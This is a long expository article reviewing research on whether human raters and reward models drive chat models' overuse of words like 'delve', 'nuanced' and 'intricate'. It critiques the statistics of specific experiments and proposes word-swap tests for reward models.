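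The counts for "delve" do not follow this pattern. They rose from 1 to 7 between the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1, in outputs of similar length. Llama 3.1, the model without Nigerian workers, used the word at least as often, although Chooi rightly draws no strong conclusion from so few cases. The broader result about formality is more interesting, but Meta may have changed other parts of its training between the two generations.

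Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched the NOW corpus, a large collection of online news, for "delve into" and concludes that such data do not support Hern's claim. The phrase was most common in several Asian countries, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. Hern could still be right, because Nigerians could use the phrase less than Malaysians but more than the British or Americans. News may also differ from the business English Hern had in mind. And the phrase nearly tripled in frequency in 2023, so if the ranking includes recent articles, it may partly reflect where journalists use ChatGPT.

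India is near the top of that list, so if people favored "delve" because it was familiar from their country's English, the Indian participants in the experiment should have been among the most willing to accept it. They chose against it instead, although suspicion of AI writing could have outweighed any fondness for the word.

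## The second test: 400 raters and words that rise after post-training

In slides for their January 2025 talk, Juzek and Ward described the preference explanation as a conjecture that needed a follow-up experiment. The follow-up, published that August, was larger than the first experiment, excluded "delve", and used abstracts that a model had written without being told which words to include. Participants chose the abstracts with more overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but judging by their figures, chance could have produced it.

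### Which words became more common in Llama

This time Juzek and Ward looked for words that become more common during post-training, meaning all the training that turns a base model into an instruct model. They used Llama 3.2-3B, a small model that Meta publishes in both versions. They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts in half, had each version continue the first halves, and compared how often each word occurred in the two sets of continuations, which contained about 2 million words each.

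"Nuanced" increased by 8,342%, so the instruct model used it about 84 times as often as the base model did. "Necessitate" increased by 1,477% and "revolutionize" by 1,160%. Juzek and Ward also collected 32 words that earlier research had found language models overuse, and 28 of them were more common in the instruct model's output. The list therefore seems to reflect much the same overuse that people had noticed in ChatGPT.

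It also contains oddities such as "radar", which increased by 2,590% because several of the abstracts were about radar and the instruct model used the word in its continuations while the base model did not. Percentages for rare words are also unstable. If the base model used a word twice and the instruct model used it 169 times, the increase would be about 8,350%. One more use by the base model would reduce it to about 5,500%.

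In their 2026 study of six model families, Juzek and colleagues limited the influence of such topic words by counting the texts that contained each word instead of its occurrences. They measured increases in percentage points, which favors words that were already common. The top of their list consists mostly of ordinary words, such as "to", "these" and "this", with "furthermore" in fifth place. The 2025 experiment used a relative measure, so it gave most weight to the rarer words that readers notice.

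Like the earlier comparisons of base and instruct models, this one cannot separate preference training from supervised fine-tuning. It also covers only one model family, and families can differ. In *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) asked whether post-training makes vocabulary more formal in the same six families. They looked up the words' origins in Wiktionary, since English words from French and Latin, such as "enhance", tend to be more formal than Germanic ones. Most of the six instruct models used a larger share of French and Latin words than their base models. Llama 3.1 was the exception. The share rose among its nouns and adverbs, but the instruct model used fewer of both, so the overall share fell. This is a reason for caution about an experiment that relies on Llama alone, although that experiment used a different version.

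### The LHF-Score

Juzek and Ward needed a way to measure how heavily an abstract uses the words on their list. They call their measure the LHF-Score, after "learning from human feedback", their term for RLHF and DPO together. For a single word w, it is

LHF-Score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (opm_I(w) − opm_B(w)) / opm_B(w)

Here opm_I(w) and opm_B(w) are the word's occurrences per million words in the output of the instruct and base models. The score is therefore the word's percentage increase divided by 1,000. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

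In the invented sentence "These results necessitate a nuanced view of risk," "necessitate" contributes 1.477 to the score and "nuanced" contributes 8.342. "Of", which increased by only 2%, contributes 0.002. If none of the other words increased, the sentence scores 9.821. Replacing "necessitate" with "require" and "nuanced" with "careful" would reduce the score to 0.002 if neither replacement had increased.

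Juzek and Ward chose relative increases because they think a single "revolutionize" is better evidence of the influence of human feedback than a single "of". But this lets a few rare words dominate the score. One "nuanced" adds more than 7.2, the average total for the high-scoring abstracts in the experiment. One "radar" adds 2.59, more than "necessitate" and "revolutionize" do, though there is no reason to think raters like it.

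### Choosing the pairs

According to Juzek and Ward, the ideal test would compare two randomly generated versions of each of tens of thousands of abstracts. But two random versions usually contain similar numbers of overused words, so detecting a subtle preference would take an enormous number of ratings. Juzek and Ward instead compared versions with very different numbers of these words.

Juzek and Ward used GPT-4o to reduce 50 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to keyword lists, then had Llama's instruct model write 500 new abstracts of about 100 words from each list. Of these 25,000 versions, they kept the 8,710 (about 174 per paper) that were between 90 and 110 words long and contained none of the 21 focal words. They found the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring version for each paper, then selected the 30 papers with the largest difference between the two, while matching the lengths. The high-scoring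 abstracts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

The second test improves on the first because the same model wrote both abstracts from the same prompt, and no one forced particular words into either.

### Who judged the abstracts

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people through Prolific and paid them about $15 an hour. They accepted participants from 29 countries and territories where English is an official or widely used language, all in the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer regions. AI companies often recruit raters in such places. About 90% of the participants were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. India, where all the participants in the first experiment lived, was not one of the 29.

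Each person saw 25 pairs and chose the abstract they preferred overall. Twenty were test pairs, and the other five checked attention and language ability or introduced the task. Each abstract appeared on a random side. Juzek and Ward used no distractor pairs this time because they thought the differences were too subtle for participants to guess the purpose of the study.

They excluded 187 people, or 46.8%. Of these, 158 had failed the attention checks, 18 had repeatedly answered too quickly, and 11 had completed fewer than 10 pairs. The 213 who remained provided 4,039 usable ratings, about 135 per pair. Juzek and Ward cite other online studies with similar losses.

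An answer counted as too quick if it took less than 40% of the minimum time needed to read the text, or roughly 15 seconds for two abstracts of typical length. Participants could still skim, but less than in the first experiment, where the limit was about nine seconds.

### How certain is the 52.4%?

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of 52.4% to 47.6% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. This is less than a third of the size of the gap against "delve" openings in the first experiment, and it is in the opposite direction.

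The main analysis was a chi-square test, which compares the observed choices with those expected from a fair coin. It gave a value of 9.4 (p < 0.01). If the 4,039 ratings were independent, this would be convincing, because a fair coin flipped that many times would produce a split at least this uneven in only about 2 of every 1,000 repeats.

As in the first experiment, however, the ratings are not independent. Each participant gave about 19 ratings, and someone who likes formal prose will tend to choose it every time. Each pair also received about 135 ratings, and if one abstract is clearer than the other, most raters may prefer it for that reason. The chi-square test treats those 135 choices as separate pieces of evidence about overused words, but they are closer to a single piece of evidence about one pair.

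Juzek and Ward also used a mixed model, a type of regression meant to account for differences between participants and between pairs. It estimated the preference at 0.524 (z = 33.2, p < 0.001). The z-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, so it measures how far the estimate is from zero. But a preference of zero would mean that nobody ever chose the high-scoring abstract. A test of whether people have a preference should compare the estimate with 0.5, which would mean no preference.

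The published numbers are enough to make this comparison:

standard error = 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.016

z against 0.5 = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.016 ≈ 1.5

This calculation is not in the paper. A z-value of 1.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13, which is not significant by the usual standard. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55.5%, so raters could have no preference or one twice as large as the estimate.

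Most of this uncertainty comes from differences between the pairs. Juzek and Ward describe the variance between pairs, 0.006, as low, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, about three times the average preference of 2.4 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, people would tend to prefer the low-scoring abstract in more than a third of such pairs. Recruiting more participants for the same 30 pairs would therefore help very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 52.4%, the experiment would have needed about 100 pairs, with the same number of ratings per pair as before.

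The pairs need this allowance because the hypothesis concerns what raters like in general, not just in these 30 pairs of abstracts. If it concerned only these pairs, the chi-square result would be better evidence, although it would still ignore repeated ratings by the same person.

The paper also reports a variance between participants of 0.104, which is very large for a choice between two options. With 213 participants, that variance alone would produce a standard error of about 0.022 (the square root of 0.104/213), but the model's z-value implies a total standard error of only 0.016. The two numbers would be compatible if the software had estimated a separate effect for every participant on every pair, instead of one effect per participant. In that case, the model did not account for repeated ratings either, and the true standard error could be greater than 0.016.

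Reanalyzing the raw ratings would settle this. Juzek and colleagues' 2026 study cites the experiment as evidence that preference training contributes to word overuse, but it does not reanalyze the ratings. Until someone does, the 52.4% figure is best treated as weak evidence that participants liked the high-scoring abstracts.

### The famous words were not in the test

The second experiment excluded every abstract that contained a focal word. This was sensible, because suspicion of "delve" may have distorted the choices in the first experiment, but it means that the second provides no direct evidence about "delve", "intricate", "underscore" or "realm".

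Juzek and Ward overlook this in their discussion. They write that nearly all the words known for overuse are more common in the instruct model's output, and then that their experiment showed that human evaluators favor "these words". But the 32 words from earlier research include all 21 focal words, so only the other 11 could have appeared in the abstracts: "commendable", "crucial", "invaluable", "meticulous", "meticulously", "notable", "noteworthy", "pivotal", "potential", "significant" and "strategically".

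The result could still apply to the focal words indirectly. If people like "pivotal" because it sounds learned, they probably liked "intricate" for the same reason before it became known as a mark of AI writing. Reactions to less notorious words may be better evidence of how raters reacted to "delve" in 2022, when it had no such reputation. But this assumes people respond to these words in similar ways, and large differences between pairs give some reason to doubt that.

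### What else differed between the abstracts

The two abstracts in a pair were written separately. Juzek and Ward took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of about 174 versions, which also selected for anything that tends to accompany overused words. For instance, an abstract containing "necessitate" may be more likely to end by explaining why the research matters. Readers who like such endings would choose it even if they disliked the word.

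Juzek and Ward acknowledge that sentence structure or style could have influenced the raters' choices. They looked through the pairs and found no clear pattern, but could not rule one out. Reading 30 pairs would probably reveal a large difference in style, but could easily miss one just large enough to move the preference by 2.4 points.

They are less worried about words like "radar". They argue that readers presumably don't care whether an abstract contains "radar", so such words only add noise and make a real preference harder to detect. That is right if the words appear at random, but "radar" increased because the instruct model picked up the subject of the abstract. An abstract that names the instrument or method may be more specific, and readers may choose it for that reason. Topic words could then create an apparent preference for high scores instead of hiding a real one.

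A word-swap test would avoid both problems, but a single word probably has very little influence. If three words contributed equally to the whole gap of 0.10, each would add about 0.03, which corresponds to a preference of 50.8%. Detecting that preference would take about 30,000 independent ratings. Replacing several words at once would require fewer ratings but make it harder to tell which word mattered.

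### Participants disfavored "nuanced"

While examining the results, Juzek and Ward noticed that the pairs with the largest differences in LHF-Score were those whose high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced". This is because the formula gives one "nuanced" 8.3 points. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time in those pairs, compared with 54.5% in the others. The overall figure was 52.4%, so about 8 of the 30 pairs must have contained "nuanced".

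If words become more common because raters like them, the word whose use increased most should instead be among the best liked.

Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants, as "delve" seems to have done in the first experiment. If participants reacted against the word because they associated it with AI, the result would be compatible with the hypothesis, as with "delve". But there is no independent evidence that participants recognized "nuanced" as a mark of AI writing, and Juzek and Ward say the idea needs more data.

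People do not always reject writing that seems artificial. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI-generated answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the standard AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. Asking both questions on the same screen may have influenced their judgments. The AI answers may also have had better content, which could outweigh any suspicion. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, however, a model wrote both abstracts, so a participant who distrusted "nuanced" could pick the other without losing much.

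The split may also be due to chance. Juzek and Ward had not planned to analyze any particular word, and 8 pairs are very few when preferences vary so much between pairs. If the variance of 0.006 also applies to these pairs, their standard error is about 3 percentage points. The 46.6% is then only about one standard error below an even split, so participants may not have disliked "nuanced".

The 54.5% for the other pairs is about 2.4 standard errors above an even split, which would normally count as significant. But this figure leaves out the "nuanced" pairs, which had the least favorable results, and removing such pairs always raises the average of the rest. A figure like 54.5% would have to come from a new experiment that excluded "nuanced" in advance to be strong evidence of what raters prefer when there is no backlash against a notorious word.

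Another possibility is that participants really did dislike the word and that Llama learned it during supervised fine-tuning, before any rater compared two answers.

### Age, region or hurried reading

Juzek and Ward discuss three reasons why raters might favor the words that models overuse. One is that raters tend to be young, and younger people may like newer vocabulary. Nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed, so if this explanation is right, the models have sped up an ordinary change between generations.

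Region is another possible explanation. Many raters live in the Global South, while most complaints about words like "delve" have come from Europe and North America. Juzek and Ward note that research has not confirmed that the overused words come from the raters' own English.

The third reason is the task itself, since hurried raters of any age or nationality may use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality.

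The experiment cannot distinguish between these reasons. Nearly all the participants were African, their average age was 30, and everyone received the same instructions. There was no group of older, British or unhurried readers to compare them with.

Giving the same pairs to different groups would help show whether age, region or hurried reading explains the preference. If age is responsible, younger Nigerians should choose the high-scoring abstracts more often than older Nigerians. If region is responsible, Nigerians should choose them more often than British people of the same age. If hurried reading is responsible, a time limit should strengthen the preference in every group. The time limit would give the clearest result, because an experimenter can assign it at random, whereas groups that differ in age or nationality may also differ in education or in how often they use chatbots.

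Such comparisons would need far more data. Suppose hurried readers choose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time and careful readers have no preference. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 6,800 ratings from each group, or 13,600 in total, even if all the ratings were independent. Both groups would read the same pairs, so the effect of one abstract happening to be better written would largely cancel out.

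Studies of readers also cannot show that a group's taste affects the model. To test this, Chooi proposes giving identical base models the same supervised fine-tuning, then training each on the judgments of raters from a different English-speaking population. In *Before Ablation*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2025) instead plan to collect new human ratings, train models on data with different amounts of overused vocabulary, and check how each model writes. They note that earlier work found that small formatting preferences cause larger changes in a model's behavior, but that the same "needs to be shown for lexical usage".

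## Do reward models favor rare words or familiar ones?

Most of the evidence suggests that reward models favor familiar words. Open reward models tend to score common words above rare ones, and human raters tend to choose answers to which a base model assigns higher probability. Both tendencies should discourage the use of a word like "intricate". They could encourage it if "familiar" means probable under a chat model, because chat models already use the word freely.

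### Every token as an answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used reward models to score every possible one-token answer. This was practical because scoring text takes little computation. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Google's Gemma 2 models have about 256,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 models about 128,000, including fragments of code, emoji and pieces of foreign words.

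The researchers tested ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They recorded each model's score for every token as the reply, then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were among the top twenty on a public leaderboard in January 2025.

They then tested whether more common English words received higher scores. Positive words tend to be more common than negative ones, which could by itself give common words higher scores, so they repeated the test controlling for each word's sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models scored common words significantly higher.

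| Word in the prompt | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst" | 7 | 8 |

Controlling for sentiment removes most of the link for "best", which suggests that the link arose largely because positive words are both common and suitable as answers. For "worst", the suitable answers are negative words, so sentiment cannot explain the link, and the control slightly strengthens it. The link is significant in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and prompt without the control and in 15 with it.

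Christian and colleagues compare this preference for common words to the mere-exposure effect, the human tendency to like things more after seeing them often. They suggest that reward models inherit the preference from the language models they were built from, which learned to give common words higher probability. This is plausible, but common words may also make better answers. People talk a lot about love and peace partly because love and peace matter. And with so many words in the analysis, even a very small link between a word's frequency and its score can be statistically significant.

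The ten models are also less independent than they look, because four started from Gemma 2 and six from versions of Llama 3.

### From one word to a paragraph

When a single word is the whole answer, its score depends mainly on what the word means. A high score for "freedom" shows that the model favors freedom as the greatest thing ever. The frequency analysis compares words with entirely different meanings, so it cannot show whether a reward model prefers ornate vocabulary, such as "intricate" over "complex" where the two mean much the same thing.

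A few of the rankings allow a comparison between near-synonyms. The 2-billion-parameter model scored "felicity", a formal word for happiness, at 4.47, above "bliss" and "JOY" (both 3.92). It also placed "sonder" near the top, a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. Christian and colleagues list "sonder" among the few tokens that score highly as both the best and the worst thing ever, so its meaning can't be the only reason for its score. A model can therefore prefer common words in general and still give a particular rare word a high score. But these are striking cases from one small model. The Llama-based model from the same developer put "freedom" first, and its highest-scoring words were nearly all plain.

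One-word answers also differ from the text that reward models learn from, which is mostly full replies. In a paragraph, "intricate" is one word among hundreds, and it may fit or clash with the words around it. The test leaves out many rare words because the models split them into several tokens.

The test can show that word frequency may slightly affect a reward model's scores, even though no rater intended it to. The same effect could explain a score gap in favor of "intricate".

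### Typicality bias in human preferences

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for a similar preference in the judgments themselves. They wanted to explain why chat models give such uniform answers, for instance by telling the same joke about coffee five times in a row. They argue that raters prefer familiar text, citing the mere-exposure effect and processing fluency, and that preference training turns this taste into repetition. Their model of the reward is

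r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r_true is the answer's real quality. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model would write that answer, and α is the weight that raters give to this probability. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares two answers to the same prompt. If the two answers are equally good, the reward gap is α times the difference in their log-probabilities, and typicality bias means that α is greater than zero.

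To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then checked whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one large base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

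By these estimates, an answer that is more typical than its rival by one standard deviation wins about 59% of the time, which is a noticeable preference. But one standard deviation is a large gap. The figures in *Verbalized Sampling* imply that the base model assigns each token of the more typical answer about 1.8 times the probability, on average, of each token of the other, so the two answers differ in far more than a few words.

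The paper also tested five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets, counting how often each model gave the winning answer the higher probability. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. They were lowest for a set of summaries judged by people (51.6% to 56.4%) and higher for UltraFeedback, which was judged by GPT-4 (57.5% to 60.2%). But the datasets also contain different tasks, so this doesn't show that LLM judges favor typical text more than people do.

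As with any existing preference data, the winning answers may have been better in other ways, and better writing may also be more predictable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to make a chat model write less predictable stories of equal quality. When they raised the randomness setting, the four stories they sampled scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the ordinary versions all scored 5. If less predictable answers are often less coherent, some of the apparent preference for typical text is a preference for coherence.

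### What typicality bias implies for "intricate"

If α is positive, preference training should make a model's favorite wordings even more common. *Verbalized Sampling* derives the size of this effect from the standard formula for RLHF. Among answers of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β (beta) is the setting that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. A smaller β gives a larger exponent, and an exponent above 1 makes probable answers more probable and improbable ones less probable.

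Suppose that at some point in a text, a base model would write "complex" 95% of the time and "intricate" 5%. With γ = 3, the trained model would write "intricate" about once in 7,000 times, which is the opposite of overusing the word.

The formula can also favor an ornate word, but only where that word is already the most likely choice. Suppose that after a certain phrase, the base model would write "intricate" 40% of the time, "complex" 35% and "detailed" 25%. With γ = 3, the share of "intricate" rises to 52%. A word that is rare in English overall can still be the most likely choice in a stock phrase, as "tapestry" may be after "a rich". Typicality bias could therefore produce more clichés, some of which contain ornate words. But this would not explain why chat models use "tapestry" in news articles, where a base model would seldom use it.

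The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimate of the bias's strength, α = 0.57, comes from the average log-probability per token. Suppose "intricate" is 20 times less probable than "complex" at one point in a 200-token answer, and the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. If α = 0.57 applied to the whole answer's log-probability, "intricate" would lower the answer's score by 0.57 × ln(20), or 1.7, and raters would choose the ornate version only 15% of the time. If it applied to the average, as in the HelpSteer analysis, the score would fall by only about 0.009, and they would choose it 49.8% of the time.

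The same conversion applies to γ. With a β of 0.05, a value researchers have used, α = 0.57 would give an exponent of 12.4. Dividing α by 200 first gives about 1.06. The HelpSteer estimate is therefore evidence of a preference for typical answers, but it does not show that this preference has much effect on any one word choice.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more data would not remove the bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce the raters' taste. The paper also reports that models' output can be either less or more varied than the text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

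### Familiar to whom?

Zhang and colleagues measure typicality with base models, which learned from text that people mostly wrote. Different text is familiar to a chat model. Juzek and Ward found that ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than human ones to Llama 2's chat version, but not to its base version. A judge that prefers familiar text would therefore have reason to favor ChatGPT's prose if its predictions resembled the chat model's, but not if they resembled the base model's.

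Nik Khah and Bahreini tracked this difference through training in two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released versions from each stage. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then measured how predictable the stories were to various other models.

The stories became more predictable after supervised fine-tuning. Their average surprisal per token, measured with an outside base model, fell by 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24.9% for Zephyr. After preference training with DPO, the total reductions were slightly smaller, at 7.0% and 24.0%. If raters' taste for typical text drove DPO, the stories should have become even more predictable.

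The stories did become more familiar to OLMo-2's own final model. On average, it gave each token about 13% more probability than the OLMo-2 base model did in the fine-tuned version's stories, and about 76% more in the DPO version's stories. Preference training seems to have moved OLMo-2 toward a style of its own rather than toward ordinary prose. Part of that style is common to chat models, because the OLMo-2 stories that were familiar to the final OLMo-2 model were largely familiar to Zephyr's trained model too (a correlation of 0.68).

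The stories' vocabulary was not measured separately, so we don't know how much of this style consists of ornate words.

### LLM judges and predictable stories

A chat model that writes in this style might also reward it when acting as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested the related possibility that training makes judges prefer predictable writing in general. Each version of each model compared 200 pairs of stories from the other family. The researchers asked which story was better, recorded the probability the model gave each choice, and averaged over both orders of presentation.

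Training barely changed the judges' preference for the more predictable story, which never grew by as much as one percentage point over the base model's. The data are compatible with a somewhat larger change, up to about 2.7 points for an average pair and 5 for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's judges leaned slightly toward predictable stories at every stage, including before any training as a chat model, while Zephyr's did not.

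This counts against the idea that LLM judges acquire a strong preference for predictable text during preference training. However, each pair compared stories from two different training stages, so the stories also differed in other ways that training changes. The researchers therefore do not claim to know whether any judge prefers more or less predictable text. They also measured predictability with base models, so a judge could be indifferent to that kind of predictability and still favor "intricate" because chat models write it.

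Other research suggests that LLM judges do like the style of chat models. According to Nik Khah and Bahreini, a 2026 study by Tutone and colleagues found that an LLM judge of creative writing preferred typical AI style to the less predictable writing of people. An earlier study by Wataoka and colleagues found that LLM judges give higher scores than human raters do to text that the LLMs find easy to predict.

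The question a judge is asked also matters. When asked which story was "more creative", the base models preferred a story to the same words in random order, but every trained judge failed this basic check. The fine-tuned version of Zephyr picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". A developer who asks a small LLM judge to reward creativity might therefore reward odd wording for its own sake. This could encourage rare words even if judges otherwise prefer familiar ones.

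### Reward models and the style of particular models

Reward models could inherit a chat model's style more directly, because developers often build them from instruct models. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that abilities from a model's earlier chat training appear to carry over when developers turn it into a reward model, and its style may too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's results also showed that reward models rank text from their own model family slightly higher on average.

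Malik and colleagues also trained a chat model against 17 reward models. When a reward model came from a different line of models than the chat model, the chat model often did much worse on later tests, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. Fein and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in style could be part of the reason. But those tests measured skills such as mathematics and following instructions, so they provide little evidence about style.

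Fein and colleagues measured the effect of style more closely. They took 4,800 answers to real users' questions and calculated how probable each was under ten chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They compared each model's probability for an answer with the median of the other nine to see whether the answer was unusually probable for that model. They then correlated the result with the scores from five reward models.

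The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in strength, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of at least one chat model. Squaring these larger correlations suggests that style is associated with roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings. The simple correction that worked for length did not remove the effect, and the researchers note that style is hard to separate from content. For example, a reward model may favor answers that sound like Qwen because Qwen is good at the kinds of questions in the sample.

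If all ten chat models overuse "intricate", the word raises an answer's probability under all of them, and subtracting the median cancels most of this effect. The study can therefore detect a preference for Qwen's style over Llama's, but it can hardly detect a preference for vocabulary the models share. A better measure of that preference would compare each answer's probability under instruct models with its probability under their base models, as Nik Khah and Bahreini did with their stories.

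A preference for this shared vocabulary could help overuse spread from older models to newer ones. But it could not explain how overuse began, because the first judges to see "delve" in a chatbot's answers were not chat models that already overused it.

### A word-swap test for reward models

Published word-swap tests of "delve", "intricate" or "tapestry" on reward models are hard to find. Researchers have tested rewrites in jargon and swaps of the phrase "rather than", but neither isolates the effect of these words. The blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France considerably raised the answer's score from an older reward model with about 7 billion parameters. This shows that an irrelevant polite phrase can change a reward, at least in a weak model, but it doesn't test the effect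 of ornate words.

A sound test of "intricate" would begin with several hundred full answers in which either "intricate" or "complex" would fit. An experimenter could choose fair substitutes using data like those in *Swords* (2021), which records whether people would consider using one word in place of another in a given context.

The swaps should go in both directions. Writers choose words to suit the sentence around them, so replacing any word may make the text slightly worse. Suppose that "intricate" raises the score by g relative to "complex", and that disturbing the original wording lowers it by d. The version with "intricate" will then outscore the version with "complex" by g + d in answers that originally contained "intricate", but by only g − d in answers that originally contained "complex". If these differences are 0.12 and −0.04, their average gives g = 0.04, and half the gap between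 them gives d = 0.08. Testing only answers that originally contained "intricate" would overestimate the word's effect by a factor of three. The method assumes that swaps do equal damage in both directions, which is a reason to check that readers find both versions natural.

The gap also has to be compared with the spread of a model's scores, because reward models use very different ranges. In the one-word experiment by Christian and colleagues, the variance of the scores was almost 12 in one model and less than 0.001 in another. A gap of 0.04 would be about 1% of a standard deviation in the first model and more than one standard deviation in the second. For ordinary answers, it makes sense to compare the gap with the spread of scores among several answers to the same prompt, because training acts on those differences. If the scores of a chat model's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation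 of 0.5, a gap of 0.04 is 8% of it.

An experimenter could also compare the score gap for "intricate" with the gap for a difference that ought to matter, such as correcting a factual error. Malik and colleagues made a similar comparison using questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. They checked whether the scores of right answers differed less from each other than from the scores of wrong ones.

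Measuring the gap takes many contexts because it will vary from one to the next. If it averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.3 across contexts, detecting it reliably takes about 800 contexts. A reward model can easily score that many, whereas Juzek and Ward's experiment with people had only 30 pairs.

To separate rarity from familiarity, the test also needs rare words that chat models do not overuse. A reward model that favors ornate vocabulary in general should score both "intricate" and an equally rare, equally formal word that chat models seldom write above "complex". One that has inherited a chat model's style should score only "intricate" higher. If word frequency drives the scores, both rare words should score lower than "complex". Swaps between two plain synonyms would show how much scores change from word substitution alone.

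To find out where a gap comes from, an experimenter could train two reward models on the same judgments, one starting from a base model and the other from its instruct version. If only the second favors "intricate", the bias probably came from the instruct model. If both do, the judgments are a more likely source, and the experimenter can check how often the word appears in chosen and rejected answers. A commenter on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* made this kind of count for web addresses, which the reward model studied there penalizes heavily. In its training data, "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the chosen one in 199. A similar count for "intricate" would be easy to make, although the answers that contain it may have won or lost for other reasons.

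## Reward models and people on answers rewritten in jargon

People usually prefer a plain answer to the same answer in technical jargon, but reward models choose the jargon version about half the time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by showing people and models the same counterfactual rewrites. Of the five common features of chatbot answers they tested, jargon is the closest to ornate vocabulary.

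### Making the two versions

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer with "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon". In the paper's example, exercise that "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes physical activity that "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

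Next, GPT-4o rewrote the jargon version in simple words, and the experiment compared only these two rewrites, leaving out the original answer. Comparing two rewrites corrects for some side effects of rewriting, but the plain version is not an ordinary chatbot answer. GPT-4o had instructions to use language that "a non-expert audience can easily understand", so people who chose this version may have liked the simplification as much as they disliked the jargon.

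### What people chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 300 people in the US and UK who had passed the platform's test for AI tasks. Participants read a question and both answers, chose an answer or declared a tie, and wrote a short reason. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

The 100 pairs needed 300 judgments, or about one per participant. This largely avoids repeated ratings by the same person, a problem that weakens Juzek and Ward's results. Because participants had to give reasons, they probably read more carefully than a hurried rater would.

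Without the ties and fully split votes, 91 pairs remained. The majority chose the jargon version in 19 of them (20.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%), so these readers clearly preferred plain language, as processing fluency would predict.

Individual participants were more divided. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as about 67%, and the jargon pairs averaged 77.3%. If every participant had a one-in-three chance of choosing the jargon version on every pair, the expected average would be 77.8%. Those two-to-one odds correspond to a reward gap of about 0.7 in favor of plain language. That is twice the gap against "delve" openings in Juzek and Ward's first experiment, but here GPT-4o had changed the vocabulary of the whole answer.

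### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues compare models with people using two measures:

- **Skew** is the percentage of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature, here the jargon version. For a reward model, this means giving it the higher score.
- **Miscalibration** is the percentage of pairs in which a model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

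Suppose people choose the jargon version in 2 of 10 pairs and a reward model chooses it in 5. The human skew is 20% and the model's is 50%. If the model's 5 pairs include both pairs in which people chose jargon, the two disagree on 3 pairs, and miscalibration is 30%. If they include only one, it is 50%, and if they include neither, it is 70%.

Both measures ignore the size of the reward gap. A reward model that scores jargon 0.01 higher in every pair has a skew of 100%. One that scores it 2 points higher in 40% of pairs and 0.1 lower in the rest has a skew of only 40%, even though it rewards jargon far more on average. The size of the gap affects training, so skew is an imperfect guide to what a chat model would learn.

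### Reward models were close to indifferent

The experiment used four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and two from the Llama 3 family. The models' average skew for jargon was 47.5%, while people's was 20.9%. The models' miscalibration was above 50%.

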